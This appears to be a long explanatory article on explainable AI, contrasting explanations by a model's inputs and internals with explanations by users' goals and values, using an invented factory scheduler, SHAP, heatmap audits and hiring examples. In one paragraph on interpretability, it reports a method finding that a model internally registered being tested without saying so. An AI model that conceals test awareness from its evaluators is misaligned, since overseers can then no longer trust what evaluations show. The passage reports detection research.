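# Explaining AI decisions by users' goals and values or by how the model works

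## Two ways to explain the same AI decision

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that aims to make AI systems and their decisions understandable to people. Much of it concerns machine learning, where a system derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The resulting system is often a black box. Buchholz (2022) observes in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that experts, like laypeople, often do not know why such methods succeed or fail. Researchers disagree about what counts as explaining how such a system works, and about whether the people affected by its decisions always need that explanation.

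In an invented example, a delivery of parts to a factory is late. A predictive model trained on the plant's past orders estimates a 70 per cent risk of shipping late under the current schedule. An optimiser, a program that searches possible schedules for the one that scores best on criteria people have set, then compares two options. Schedule A keeps the current order of work and waits for the parts. Schedule B starts with the jobs that can go ahead without them. The optimiser recommends B, and a production planner has to accept or overrule the recommendation.

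If the planner asks why, an engineer might answer, "The late delivery raised the predicted risk more than any other input did, and schedule B scored best in the optimiser's search." This is a model-internal explanation, which explains a decision in terms of the model's inputs, parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or computations. The production manager might answer, "Reordering the jobs gives us the best chance of meeting the date we promised the customer, which is worth some extra machine set-ups." This is a goal-based explanation, which cites the goals, values or trade-offs that a decision serves.

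Philosophers call explanations by purpose teleological. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) contrasts them with explanations by mechanism, using the example of a door. We can say that the door opened because she kicked it, or that she opened it to let her friends in. Both explanations can be true of the same event, and which is more useful depends on the question. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) cites a study by Vasilyeva and colleagues in which people rated information about purpose as more useful when they had to name a thing's function, and information about mechanism as more useful when they had to name a cause.

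Goal-based explanation suits the factory's optimiser better than its predictive model. The predictive model only estimates a risk, so "to keep our promise" does not explain the figure of 70 per cent. But people chose the optimiser's criteria. Its weight on punctuality is both a number in the program and a record of what the plant values, so it can appear in both kinds of explanation.

The planner may also worry about who checked the system and who answers for it if schedule B goes wrong. An institutional explanation (some authors say "social") is an account of who runs, checks and answers for a system, and under what rules. Stakeholder-oriented explanation is the umbrella term for any explanation that someone chooses for the recipient or states in terms of what matters to them.

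### Common forms of explanation and ways to judge them

Most technical methods relate a decision to features of its input, as Kasirzadeh (2021) notes in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*. A feature attribution method assigns each input a share of the model's output. For the factory, it might produce a bar chart with the longest bar for the late delivery and a shorter one for the queue at a busy machine. SHAP, the common software for this, estimates each input's Shapley value, which is its average marginal contribution to the output over all orders of adding inputs. When the input is a picture, the explanation is often a heatmap laid over it to mark the regions the model treats as most relevant. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) show one for a traffic camera in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, where red patches mark the parts of the image that counted most towards the verdict "congested".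 They warn that users find such images hard to interpret when the patches do not fall on anything meaningful.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to be different. In Buchholz's example, a lender turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells her that she would have got the loan if she earned £45,000. In the factory example, the explanation might be that the optimiser would have recommended schedule A if the parts had been due on Tuesday instead of Friday. Such statements connect inputs to outputs without describing what happens inside the model, so they are model-internal only in the broad sense. They can also convey a goal. Gyevnar and colleagues consider a self-driving car that stops for pedestrians. An explanation can vary the cause, saying that the car would have driven on if nobody had been crossing, or vary the action, saying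 that it would have run people over if it had not stopped. The second explanation shows the purpose of stopping.

Faithfulness, also called "fidelity", is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the decision. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) call it "veracity" in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* and argue that a made-up explanation can be worse than none because it may mislead. The surest remedy is to generate the explanation from the component that made the decision, or from a log of what that component did. If the explanation comes from a stand-in model, developers can test it by changing the stated reason and checking whether the behaviour changes too. The same test works on the manager's sentence about the promised date. If the sentence is faithful, removing the promise from the optimiser's criteria should reduce schedule B's lead over schedule A.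 If the lead stays the same, the sentence is plausible but unfaithful.

Explanations also affect people's trust in a system and their reliance on it, which researchers measure separately. Trust is an attitude of confidence in the system, usually measured by questionnaire. Reliance is the observed behaviour of following the system's advice. A planner can tick "I trust this system" and still redo every schedule by hand. Reliance is appropriate when people follow good advice and reject bad advice. According to Langer and colleagues, users who trust too little keep supervising or interfering with a system that works, while users who trust too much stop questioning its output even when they should.

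### Reasoning traces in early expert systems

Researchers met a similar problem in the 1970s and 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied if-then rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. The best known was MYCIN, a Stanford program that diagnosed infections and recommended antibiotics. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the MYCIN team's own history, its explanations began when a developer added a debugging command that displayed the current rule, and the team realised that an English version might help physicians too. Later, a physician could type WHY repeatedly to see how a rule served the program's broader goals, or HOW to see the rules beneath it. But the answers were only the rules, without the medical reasons behind them. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline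 to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule included neither fact. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls knowing what all the words in the rule meant without understanding why it was correct. Preece and colleagues write that developers, too, often found the traces of such systems hard to interpret, and that end-users found them largely unintelligible because subject-matter experts did not recognise the reasoning as anything like their own. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, links this to the failure of early systems to win adoption. Researchers later rebuilt the rules so that experts could recognise the reasoning, but by then the boom in expert systems was nearly over.

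### Fitting the recipient and citing the goal

One response to MYCIN's shortcomings was to tailor explanations, which means choosing their content, detail or form to suit a particular recipient's task. Researchers often treat tailoring and goal-based explanation as the same thing, but they are independent. Suppose an analyst cuts a feature chart from forty inputs to three so that a manager can read it quickly. The chart is now tailored to the manager, but it still explains the decision by the model's inputs rather than by the manager's goals.

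*Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1982) describes an early prototype that tailored explanations to the user's expertise. Users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10, and each medical concept had a complexity score. To explain a chain of causes, the program kept the end point and any concepts between the user's level and a ceiling two points higher, and skipped most of the others. If a user at level 3 asked how overactive parathyroid glands cause kidney stones, the program named one step in between, too much calcium in the blood. If the user asked for more detail, the program raised the ceiling by another two points and added bone breakdown and calcium in the urine. A user at level 7 who asked how the glands lead to bone breakdown read about cyclic AMP and osteoclasts, the cells that break bone down. The level of detail varies greatly between users,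 but every version explains biological causes and none refers to what the patient or doctor is trying to achieve.

*Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) takes up the same task for machine learning. The same evidence about a prediction has to serve clinicians who want to inspect each feature's contribution, patients who need accessible language that does not alarm them, and data scientists who study how the attributions behave. These explanations are tailored to their audiences but still based on feature attributions. An explanation can also be goal-based without being tailored, as it would be if the factory put the manager's sentence about the promised date on every screen in the building, for planners, operators and visitors alike.

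Part of the confusion comes from the word "goal". Buchholz sorts explanations by topic (what to explain), stakeholder (to whom), instrument (how) and goal (why), where "goal" means the purpose of explaining. An engineer looking for a bug has a goal in that sense, and may want to see only parameters. Clancey describes MYCIN's answers as entirely in terms of its rules and goals, but those goals were the program's own sub-tasks, such as finding out whether the patient was receiving steroids. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), a review, contrasts "data-driven" XAI, which explains a decision by the input data, with "goal-driven" XAI, which aims for robots and software agents that can justify their behaviour to a lay user. That definition specifies a lay audience, although an engineer may also want to know what a robot was trying to do.

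Winikoff and colleagues' scoresheet is a checklist for specifying or assessing how well a system explains itself. It has one box for whether the system can customise explanations for individuals and a separate list of the concepts its explanations use, including features, goals, preferences and values. A system can get a tick in either place without the other. This distinction matters when interpreting experiments. If planners decide better with a three-bar chart than with a forty-bar chart, the result supports tailoring explanations but isn't evidence about whether they should refer to goals.

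### What each stakeholder wants

A stakeholder is anyone who builds, uses, oversees or is affected by an AI system. Langer and colleagues divide stakeholders into five classes. They drew on more than 100 publications to list the interests that explanations might serve, and picked out two important ones for each class.

| Class | In the invented factory | Two main interests, after Langer and colleagues |
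| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | The planner who accepts or overrules schedule B | Advice they can work with; trust that matches the system's quality |
| Developers | The engineers who built the predictor and the optimiser | Checking that the system works as intended; better performance |
| Affected parties | Operators whose shifts move, customers whose orders drop back | Fair treatment; decisions on morally acceptable grounds |
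| Deployers | The plant director who brought the system in | Acceptance by staff; compliance with the law |
| Regulators | Officials and lawmakers who set rules for such systems | Trustworthy systems; a way to establish who is accountable for a mistake |

In their model, an explanation affects these interests only through understanding. An explainability approach (a method such as SHAP, or a method together with a person who presents its results) provides information that helps a stakeholder understand the system, and this understanding affects how far the stakeholder's interest is satisfied. Context influences both how much the information helps the stakeholder understand and how much that understanding satisfies the interest. A planner with two minutes before the shift starts will probably get less out of a chart than one with an hour. The model is useful mainly for finding where an explanation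 fails. When planners keep rejecting good schedules despite an explanation, the plant can ask whether the chart contained the wrong information, whether the planners misread it, or whether they understood it and object to something else.

Understanding a system does not always give people what they want from it. Langer and colleagues distinguish between whether a system has a property and whether a person can tell if it does. For example, an explanation might show the operators that schedule B puts all the overtime on the night shift. They can then judge whether the schedule is fair, but the explanation doesn't make it any fairer. Better understanding can also lower a user's trust by exposing when a system fails. People's interests can conflict too. In an earlier experiment by Langer and other colleagues, extra information about an automated personnel selection system made it seem more transparent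 but less acceptable, which might suit a regulator and worry the company that deployed it.

The list of interests is less well supported than the model. Most of the publications behind it assert that explanations serve a given interest without testing the claim. When a publication did not say whose interest it was, Langer and colleagues decided themselves, mostly by common sense. The table is best read as a set of reasonable hypotheses.

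Other authors group people differently. Preece and colleagues identify four communities: developers, theorists who study how neural networks work, ethicists and users. They suggest, admitting the risk of overgeneralising, that developers and theorists care more about how a system is built, and users and ethicists more about what it does. A technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) lists ten classes, including separate ones for data providers, evaluators and auditors. The lists agree most about developers. According to *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025), explanations for developers must put technical faithfulness and fine detail first. Other people's questions vary. In an example from *GFGE* (2026), a framework for comparing XAI methods, a domain expert asks whether a prediction fits what the field already knows, while an affected person asks why the outcome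 occurred or what could change it.

Even so, a role is only a rough guide. *Beyond expertise and roles* (2021) drops role lists and describes what people know separately from what they need, since two people with the same job title can differ in both. For *Explainable AI* (2023), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, 16 of whom had experience in more than one role. The interviews showed that some stakeholders need to understand a system well enough to explain it to somebody else. The factory planner has to do this at the start of every shift, when the operators want to know why their jobs have moved.

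## The case for explaining the model itself

The production manager's sentence about the promised date would sound just as convincing if the factory's predictive model had a fault. Suppose the plant's clerks used to record late deliveries in batches on Fridays, and the model learned to raise the risk for any order updated on a Friday. It predicted past orders well because Friday updates and late parts went together. Then the clerks change their routine, and the model starts to flag punctual orders and miss late ones. The manager's sentence is still true, because the optimiser is still set to keep the promised date. An engineer who checks which inputs change the risk estimate can find the Friday rule even before the routine changes, while the model's accuracy still looks fine.

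The Friday rule is a shortcut, a pattern that gives right answers in the training data for reasons that may not hold later. Examining the model can also expose errors in the data, such as a supplier's delivery dates with the day and month swapped, and it can expose bias. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, describe a lender whose model uses applicants' gender, which is illegal in many countries. The lender tells a woman that it would have approved her loan if she had earned more, spent ten more years in her job and asked for $100,000 less. This is true and sounds reasonable, but the lender does not tell her that the model would also have approved her if her recorded gender had been male. She could not discover this from the lender's explanation, however clearly it was written, but an auditor with access to the model could change the gender entry and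 see the decision change.

Martens and colleagues separate the question of why a system turned down an applicant from the question of why she is a poor credit risk. The answers can differ because a model can predict accurately from stand-ins for the real causes. A sensible account of her finances explains why she is a poor risk, but somebody has to examine the model to find out why it turned her down.

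Developers need those answers to debug a model and improve its training data, and auditors and regulators may need them to establish that it complies with the law. In *Explainable AI-Driven Quality and Condition Monitoring in Smart Manufacturing*, Ahangar, Farhat and colleagues (2026) argue that when safety, quality or regulation is at stake in a factory, being able to audit a decision matters as much as predicting accurately. They also warn that people who rely too heavily on AI may do well in familiar situations but struggle in new ones.

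### A worked Shapley value

Feature attribution is the usual way to do such a check on tabular data. Two inputs to the factory's predictive model are the supplier's delay and the load on the busy machine. The model estimates the risk of shipping late at 0.10 with neither input known, 0.40 with the delay alone, 0.20 with the load alone and 0.70 with both. Together the inputs raise the estimate by 0.60, and the problem is how to divide that rise between them.

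The answer depends on which input comes first, so the Shapley value averages over both orders.

| Order of adding the inputs | Delay adds | Load adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay first, then load | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 |
| Load first, then delay | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The shares add up to 0.60, and adding the starting 0.10 gives the model's estimate of 0.70. Exact Shapley values always account for the whole prediction in this way, which is one reason people like them.

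SHAP needs an estimate for each combination of known and unknown inputs, which means four estimates for two inputs but more than a billion for thirty, so it usually approximates. It also needs a definition of "unknown". Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues (2024) explain in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* that SHAP starts from the prediction the model would be expected to make if every input were unknown, and that it usually assumes the inputs are independent to keep the computation manageable. In a factory they rarely are, because late parts hold up jobs, which lengthens queues. If SHAP ignores that link, it may test the model on combinations of delay and load that never occur in the plant, and the model's outputs for those combinations mean little.

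Even with exact figures, a planner could easily read too much into the chart. The delay's share of 0.40 doesn't mean that punctual parts would cut the risk by 0.40, because the calculation compares the delay with "unknown", not with "on time". The chart also doesn't show how the two problems compound each other. Alone, the delay adds 0.30 and the load adds 0.10, but together they add 0.60, and the calculation splits the extra 0.20 equally between them. This interaction may be the most useful fact for the planner, since it suggests that shortening the queue would help most on days when parts are late. However, the model may have learned that long queues accompany late shipping without causing it. The numbers also don't show whether schedule B would be any better or how much the customer would mind a late order.

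### Heatmaps and how to test them

Grad-CAM, one of the most common methods for making heatmaps, works on networks that pass an image through layers of small pattern detectors. Each detector in a late layer produces a coarse grid showing where in the image its pattern appears. For each grid, Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for a given verdict would change if the grid's values changed slightly, and uses the result as the grid's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the original picture.

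The heatmap usually looks plausible, so researchers need a test that doesn't depend on how it looks. In a deletion test, they blank out pixels in order, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and record the model's confidence in its original prediction at each step. If the heatmap is faithful, confidence drops sharply early on, so a smaller area under the confidence curve is better. An insertion test starts with a blank image and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better.

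Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, ran these tests on maps of semiconductor wafers, in which the failed chips form patterns such as rings and scratches. They trained several networks to recognise nine classes of pattern. Two of them, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, suit Grad-CAM. A third, ViT-Tiny, is a transformer, which cuts the image into patches and uses "attention" weights to control how information moves between them. They explained it with Attention Rollout, which multiplies the attention weights from layer to layer to estimate each patch's contribution. They also tried RISE, a slower method that doesn't use the network's internals. It hides random parts of the image 4,000 times and gives the most weight to areas that were visible when the model's confidence was high.

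The table gives the area under the deletion curve for 198 wafers per network, as Jia and colleagues measured it.

| Network and its own heatmap method | Blanking by heatmap | Blanking in random order | Blanking by RISE | Blurring by heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |

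The two Grad-CAM heatmaps did no better than a random ordering of pixels. With the wafer removed from the background, ResNet18's maps had nearly the same red blob in the upper-left corner for every class of defect. The ResNet18 classifiers were also more accurate than ViT-Tiny, with a balanced accuracy of about 0.90 against 0.80, so a good model can have a useless heatmap. The RISE figures show that some pixels strongly affected both networks' predictions and that Grad-CAM failed to identify them. Grad-CAM also performed at chance on ViT-Tiny, so the choice of network doesn't explain the failure. Low resolution probably contributed, because the images were only 64 pixels square and Grad-CAM's grid is much coarser than that.

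The table's last column shows that when Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead of blanking them, Attention Rollout lost its lead and ResNet18's Grad-CAM came out best. They argue that blanking is the better test here, since a blank pixel on a wafer map means there is no chip, whereas blurring can leave traces of a compact defect. That seems reasonable, but blanking can also create wafers unlike any in the training data, and a network's response to those is hard to interpret. Results also reversed on a second set of images, photographs of objects such as carpets and transistors, where Grad-CAM beat RISE on the networks suited to Grad-CAM. Jia and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, heatmap method and test, and that anyone who deploys a heatmap should report all three. A factory therefore has to run the tests on its own models and images, because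 a good result from elsewhere may not carry over.

The photographs also came with outlines of the real defects. ViT-Tiny's heatmaps overlapped with those outlines more than the other networks' own heatmaps did, yet had the worst deletion score, so an engineer checking by eye would have preferred the least faithful map. This is a problem for much of the factory research, including the work of Ahangar and colleagues, who applied Grad-CAM, SHAP and other methods to castings, metal surfaces and machine noise. They judged the results by whether the highlighted areas made physical sense, without a quantitative measure of explanation quality. A heatmap can match a visible defect even when the model used something else. An experiment with workers at the manufacturer Siemens tested a separate question, whether heatmaps help the inspectors who see them.

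### Attributions for a factory scheduler

Fischer and colleagues applied attribution to scheduling at a large German maker of household appliances. A pre-assembly station there makes eight types of product, which are held in a limited buffer until they go to one of four final-assembly stations. A program, called an agent, chooses which type to make next, in lots of 50. The agent learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting its behaviour according to a numerical reward. The reward mainly penalised letting a product become "critical", meaning that demand over the next 24 hours was high relative to how long the stock would last. It also penalised the setup work needed to switch the station to a different product.

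Before interpreting any attributions, Fischer and colleagues wrote down what they expected. Low stock or high demand for a product should push the agent towards making it. So should having just made that product, because making it again avoids a new set-up, unless another product had become critical. They then ran DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, and Input × Gradient, a method from the Captum software library that multiplies each input by the output's sensitivity to a small change in it.

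For product 5, which the agent made most often, the results matched expectations. The largest Input × Gradient value was −0.17, for product 5's own stock, meaning that the agent was less likely to make another lot when there was more in stock. Ample stock of product 8 had a value of +0.12, presumably because it left the station free for product 5, and having just made product 5 had a value of +0.10. DeepSHAP matched expectations more often than Input × Gradient, whose values for rarely made products were too small to interpret, and did so again for a different production week. Fischer and colleagues preferred DeepSHAP, although they thought Shapley values might be harder to communicate.

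Their main complaint is about how people use such methods. Researchers often present a chart and an explanation that fits it, without stating beforehand what result would prove the explanation wrong. The charts also tend to relate inputs to outputs in terms that suit data scientists, although the audience is planners who know about buffers and set-ups. They propose a workflow that compares the attributions with written hypotheses. If the two match, planners receive the hypotheses in plain language instead of dozens of plots. If they don't, the team checks the hypotheses against the data, then checks the attribution method, and finally the agent itself. The planner gets an explanation in terms of the agent's objectives, after an engineer has checked it against the agent's inputs.

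The study's hypotheses were rather forgiving, though, because opposite results can both count as support. If having just made product 5 favours making it again, the agent is saving set-ups, and if it has the opposite effect, another product must have become critical. When high long-term demand for product 1 favoured making product 8, Fischer and colleagues suggested afterwards that product 8 was probably running low. A stricter test would pick a situation in advance and name the result that would count against the hypothesis. The researchers also had to rebuild the agent's network to run the methods, and the copy disagreed with the original in five cases. They didn't measure faithfulness or test the explanations on planners, so the study supports the workflow as a way to catch gross errors but doesn't show how well it works for its intended audience.

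### Research on the internals of large models

SHAP and heatmaps mostly relate a model's inputs to its output. Mechanistic interpretability, a more ambitious field, tries to work out the steps in between, and now mainly studies large language models. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the hope of reading a network like a computer program. One obstacle is that a single neuron, the basic unit of a network, can contribute to several computations depending on context. Another is that strong connections can link parts of the network that never work together in practice.

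Two leading teams have scaled back this ambition. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could make measurable progress. Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but more tractable to translate its internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses these translations in monitoring, but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main safeguard.

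*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such translator. One copy of a language model is trained to describe internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's internal activity registered that it was being tested, although its output never mentioned the test. Other methods supported the finding. This is a clear argument for explaining the model itself, since someone reading only the output would have missed what the method found. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so each description still needs checking.

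Some researchers think it is too early to give up on fully understanding models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. Even if individual neurons are readable, there would still be many to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word or word fragment to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, and the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty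 times as many as the smallest.

### Misleading approximations and interpretable models

SHAP and Grad-CAM are extra algorithms applied to a finished model. Martens and colleagues find it ironic that the field tries to solve the problem of complexity by adding another complex layer. That layer can be wrong. An explanation might cite an applicant's stable employment when the model never used it, or approximate SHAP might identify different inputs as important across two runs with different random numbers. Accurate explanations can also mislead. In another of their examples, a carmaker responds to a crash by publishing explanations that point to poor roads and human error but omit the car's delayed braking.

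Supporters of explaining how the model works can reply that at least some of these faults are measurable. A team can rerun SHAP with new random numbers, change the input that an explanation cites, or compare a heatmap with a random one. It will need more than one test, because heatmaps that hardly change from one wafer to the next can score very well on stability, as DenseNet121's did in the inspection audit. But these tests wouldn't expose the carmaker's or the lender's selective disclosure, because each statement they chose to publish would pass a faithfulness test. Letting somebody independent query the model can protect against that, which is an argument for more access to it.

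A more radical reply is to stop explaining black boxes and use models that people can read directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose 2019 article Martens and colleagues cite, argues that a separate explanation of a black box cannot be perfectly faithful: if it matched the model in every case, it would be an equivalent model and nobody would need the original. She also disputes that readable models must be less accurate, especially on tabular data with meaningful inputs. The factory could replace its predictor with a short decision tree that checks whether the parts will arrive after the planned start, then whether the queue exceeds eight hours, and reports the share of similar past orders that shipped late. An engineer would see the Friday rule in the tree at once. Some researchers have tried this even in image inspection. A wafer classifier by Park and Kim, cited by Jia and colleagues,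 uses fuzzy rules, which allow a condition to be partly true.

A readable model seems the best place to start for the late-order predictor, which has a modest table of inputs, and a black box should replace it only if it is meaningfully more accurate. This approach is harder to apply to the appliance maker's scheduler. According to Fischer and colleagues, exact mathematical models only suit smaller scheduling problems, and simpler rules of thumb tend to produce schedules that are better only than similar ones. A decision tree with thousands of branches would be no easier to read than a neural network. Legibility also has a limit. Physicians could read the exact tetracycline rule that MYCIN followed without learning why it was a good one.

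## The case for explaining by goals and values

MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to children didn't mention that the drug can permanently blacken their teeth. It also left out someone's judgement that preventing this was worth giving up a useful antibiotic. A physician whose young patient might die without the drug would weigh this differently, but would have to know the reason for the rule to tell when to break it. Supporters of goal-based explanation argue that machine-learning systems also depend on such value judgements, and that a list of influential inputs leaves them out.

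### Value judgements in a hiring model

Kasirzadeh develops the argument through an imagined job applicant called Nora. A company rejects Nora on the recommendation of a neural network that has learned to predict job performance from other people's CVs. A feature attribution might show that short stays in earlier jobs counted most against her. That answers one question about the rejection, but people had made several choices before the network received Nora's CV, and different choices could have led to a different result.

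The designers chose the features, such as age, education, gender and time spent in previous jobs. If Nora has overcome extremely difficult circumstances, the network cannot take that into account, because no feature records it. The designers also chose how to measure what the system should promote. Kasirzadeh cites a study of healthcare systems that measured how much patients would benefit from care by predicting what their care would cost, which harmed Black patients. For Nora's job, the designers may have defined success partly as a low chance of quitting. They also had to decide which mistakes matter more. An employer who fears bad hires will accept more wrongful rejections, and data cannot settle whether that is right. Philosophers call the problem of weighing such mistakes inductive risk.

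An explanation can therefore be true and clear but still unacceptable. If the network rejected Nora because she is a woman, an attribution that ranks gender first is accurate, but Kasirzadeh argues that it is not a good explanation, because the system should never have used gender. The example supports both sides of the debate, since Nora needs the attribution to learn that the system used her gender and a value judgement to see why that is wrong.

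Kasirzadeh proposes adding explanations of the system's design, some of them mathematical, to feature-based explanations when a decision has serious consequences. A program that sorts dog photographs by breed for fun doesn't need these additional explanations. The argument establishes that values help to produce decisions, but not that knowing those values helps people judge a system better. Kasirzadeh suggests experiments to find out whether it does.

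### Explanations need a purpose

Buchholz reaches a related conclusion by starting from the purpose of an explanation. If an explanation is meant to help somebody know or do something, we can't choose a good one until we have settled the topic, the stakeholder and the goal. Identifying the stakeholder isn't enough, because one person may have several questions that need different answers. For example, a loan applicant interested in machine learning may ask both why the lender turned her down and how its system works internally.

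The same explanation can also succeed for one goal and fail for another. Telling the applicant that she would have got the loan if she earned £45,000 gives her grounds to contest the decision. As advice it may be useless, because the patterns in a model need not match cause and effect in her life. For instance, she might have to change jobs to earn more, and the lender's model might then lower her score because she is a new employee.

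Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, conclude more harshly that researchers should throw away an explanation technique if they can't think of any context in which it helps somebody. Their main concern is evaluation. Developers can check an image classifier against the correct labels, but explanations have no correct labels. Knowing a technique's purpose gives researchers a standard, because they can test whether a debugging technique helps developers find more bugs, or whether advice to rejected applicants works. Different purposes can also require different explanations. An applicant can't change her age, so advice on what to change should leave it out, whereas an explanation meant to help her challenge discrimination should include it.

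These arguments support tailoring explanations, but they don't yet support citing goals, since an engineer may need only parameters. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2019) provides part of the argument for citing goals. It treats trust as a decision to accept an output and act on it, which is closer to reliance than to an attitude. That decision depends on a person's interests, goals, resources, risk aversion and knowledge. Two planners could read the same accurate account of the optimiser and reasonably act differently, because one has a customer who cancels after a single late order and the other has a machine that often breaks during set-ups. Each must judge whether the system's priorities suit their situation, so both need to know what those priorities are.

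Explanations by purpose also seem to come easily to people. Páez cites psychological research suggesting that people often prefer them to mechanistic explanations and find them less demanding, and participants in the driving study by Gyevnar and colleagues readily ascribed purposes to self-driving cars. People who know a thing's purpose also know what it is supposed to do, which they can't learn from its mechanism alone.

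Yet Páez rejects purpose as a substitute for mechanism. People who know only a model's purpose and which outputs go with which inputs can't tell whether its patterns will hold in new data or establish who is to blame for a harmful decision. In the case of the Friday rule, a planner could know why the plant bought its predictor and still have no warning of the fault. Freiesleben and König add a distinction between a justification, which gives good reasons for a decision, and an explanation, which gives the actual ones. The production manager's sentence about the promised date could be either, so someone would have to test separately whether the stated goal is the system's real one. None of these philosophers would accept the manager's sentence on its own, but their arguments support adding goals to an explanation when the recipient has to judge a priority.

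### The trade-off between schedules A and B

Suppose the factory's optimiser picks the schedule with the lowest score. The plant has set the score to rise by 10 points for each late hour and 5 for each changeover, or machine set-up.

| | Schedule A | Schedule B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late hours | 6 | 2 |
| Changeovers | 1 | 4 |
| Cost of lateness | 60 | 20 |
| Cost of changeovers | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 65 | 40 |

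Schedule B cuts lateness by 40 points but adds 15 points of changeovers. In the planner's terms, the plant avoids four late hours by doing three extra changeovers.

The recommendation depends on the weights. If a late hour adds *w* penalty points and a changeover still adds 5, schedule A totals 6*w* + 5 and schedule B totals 2*w* + 20. B has the lower total when *w* is above 3.75. A planner who thinks a late hour deserves only 3 points should prefer A, which then totals 23 against 26 for B.

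The planner can now accept every figure the system produced and still reject its recommendation. For example, the customer may have said that a few hours' delay won't matter, while each changeover risks breaking a worn tool. A chart showing that the late delivery raised the predicted risk gives the planner no way to raise this objection, because it covers only the prediction and not the priority the planner disputes.

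The calculation also helps a planner who accepts the priority but doubts the prediction. At the plant's weights, the three extra changeovers are worth making if B saves more than an hour and a half of lateness. B would therefore still score better than A if it ran four hours late instead of two, as long as the estimate for A was right. If the planner suspects a larger error, the next step is to examine the model. Operators can make a different complaint. If B puts all the overtime on the night shift and the table has no row for overtime, their concern had no weight in the optimiser's choice.

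But people may not be good at judging weights in the abstract. In an experiment from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), participants had to pick scoring rules that would improve a learning program's behaviour. They succeeded 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the rules, and 93 per cent when they also saw a measure of how well each rule matched a person's preferences among sample behaviours. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) draws on decision analysts' long-standing practice of asking people to compare specific alternatives, because people overlook trade-offs when they state their preferences in general terms. The factory would probably learn more by showing the planner both schedules and asking whether four hours are worth three changeovers than by asking whether 10 is the right number.

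### Splitting a score into its objectives

Software can produce this kind of explanation automatically if its designers keep the objectives separate. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) does this for a robot that drives through a building and has to arrive quickly, avoid collisions and keep out of private areas. The designers give each objective a name and a way of measuring it. The planning program finds the route with the lowest weighted total across the objectives, then reports the expected result for each one separately. For intrusiveness, where a total would mean little, it counts the places where the robot would be "somewhat intrusive" or "very intrusive".

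For each objective, the program then searches for another route that does better by a set amount. It keeps only routes that nobody could improve on one objective without making another worse. This rules out comparisons with plainly bad routes, which would make the chosen route look better than it is. Finally, the program fills in a sentence template with the alternative's gains and losses and a statement that the gains are not worth the losses. For example, the robot might reject a route that is five minutes shorter because the expected number of collisions would be 0.4 higher. If no route does better on an objective, the program reports that the chosen route is already the best possible on that objective.

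Sukkerd and colleagues tested the method by asking people whether the robot's route was the best available for a given set of preferences. The explanations significantly improved both their accuracy and their confidence. Judging the route is close to the factory planner's task, and it is a better test than asking people whether they liked the explanation.

The search for alternatives matters because comparing a schedule with only one other can mislead. Suppose the factory also had a schedule C with three late hours and three changeovers. At the plant's weights its penalty is 45 points, so B is still best. But if a planner gives each late hour 4 points, the penalties are 29 for A, 28 for B and 27 for C. An explanation that compared B only with A would steer this planner to B, even though C fits the planner's priorities best.

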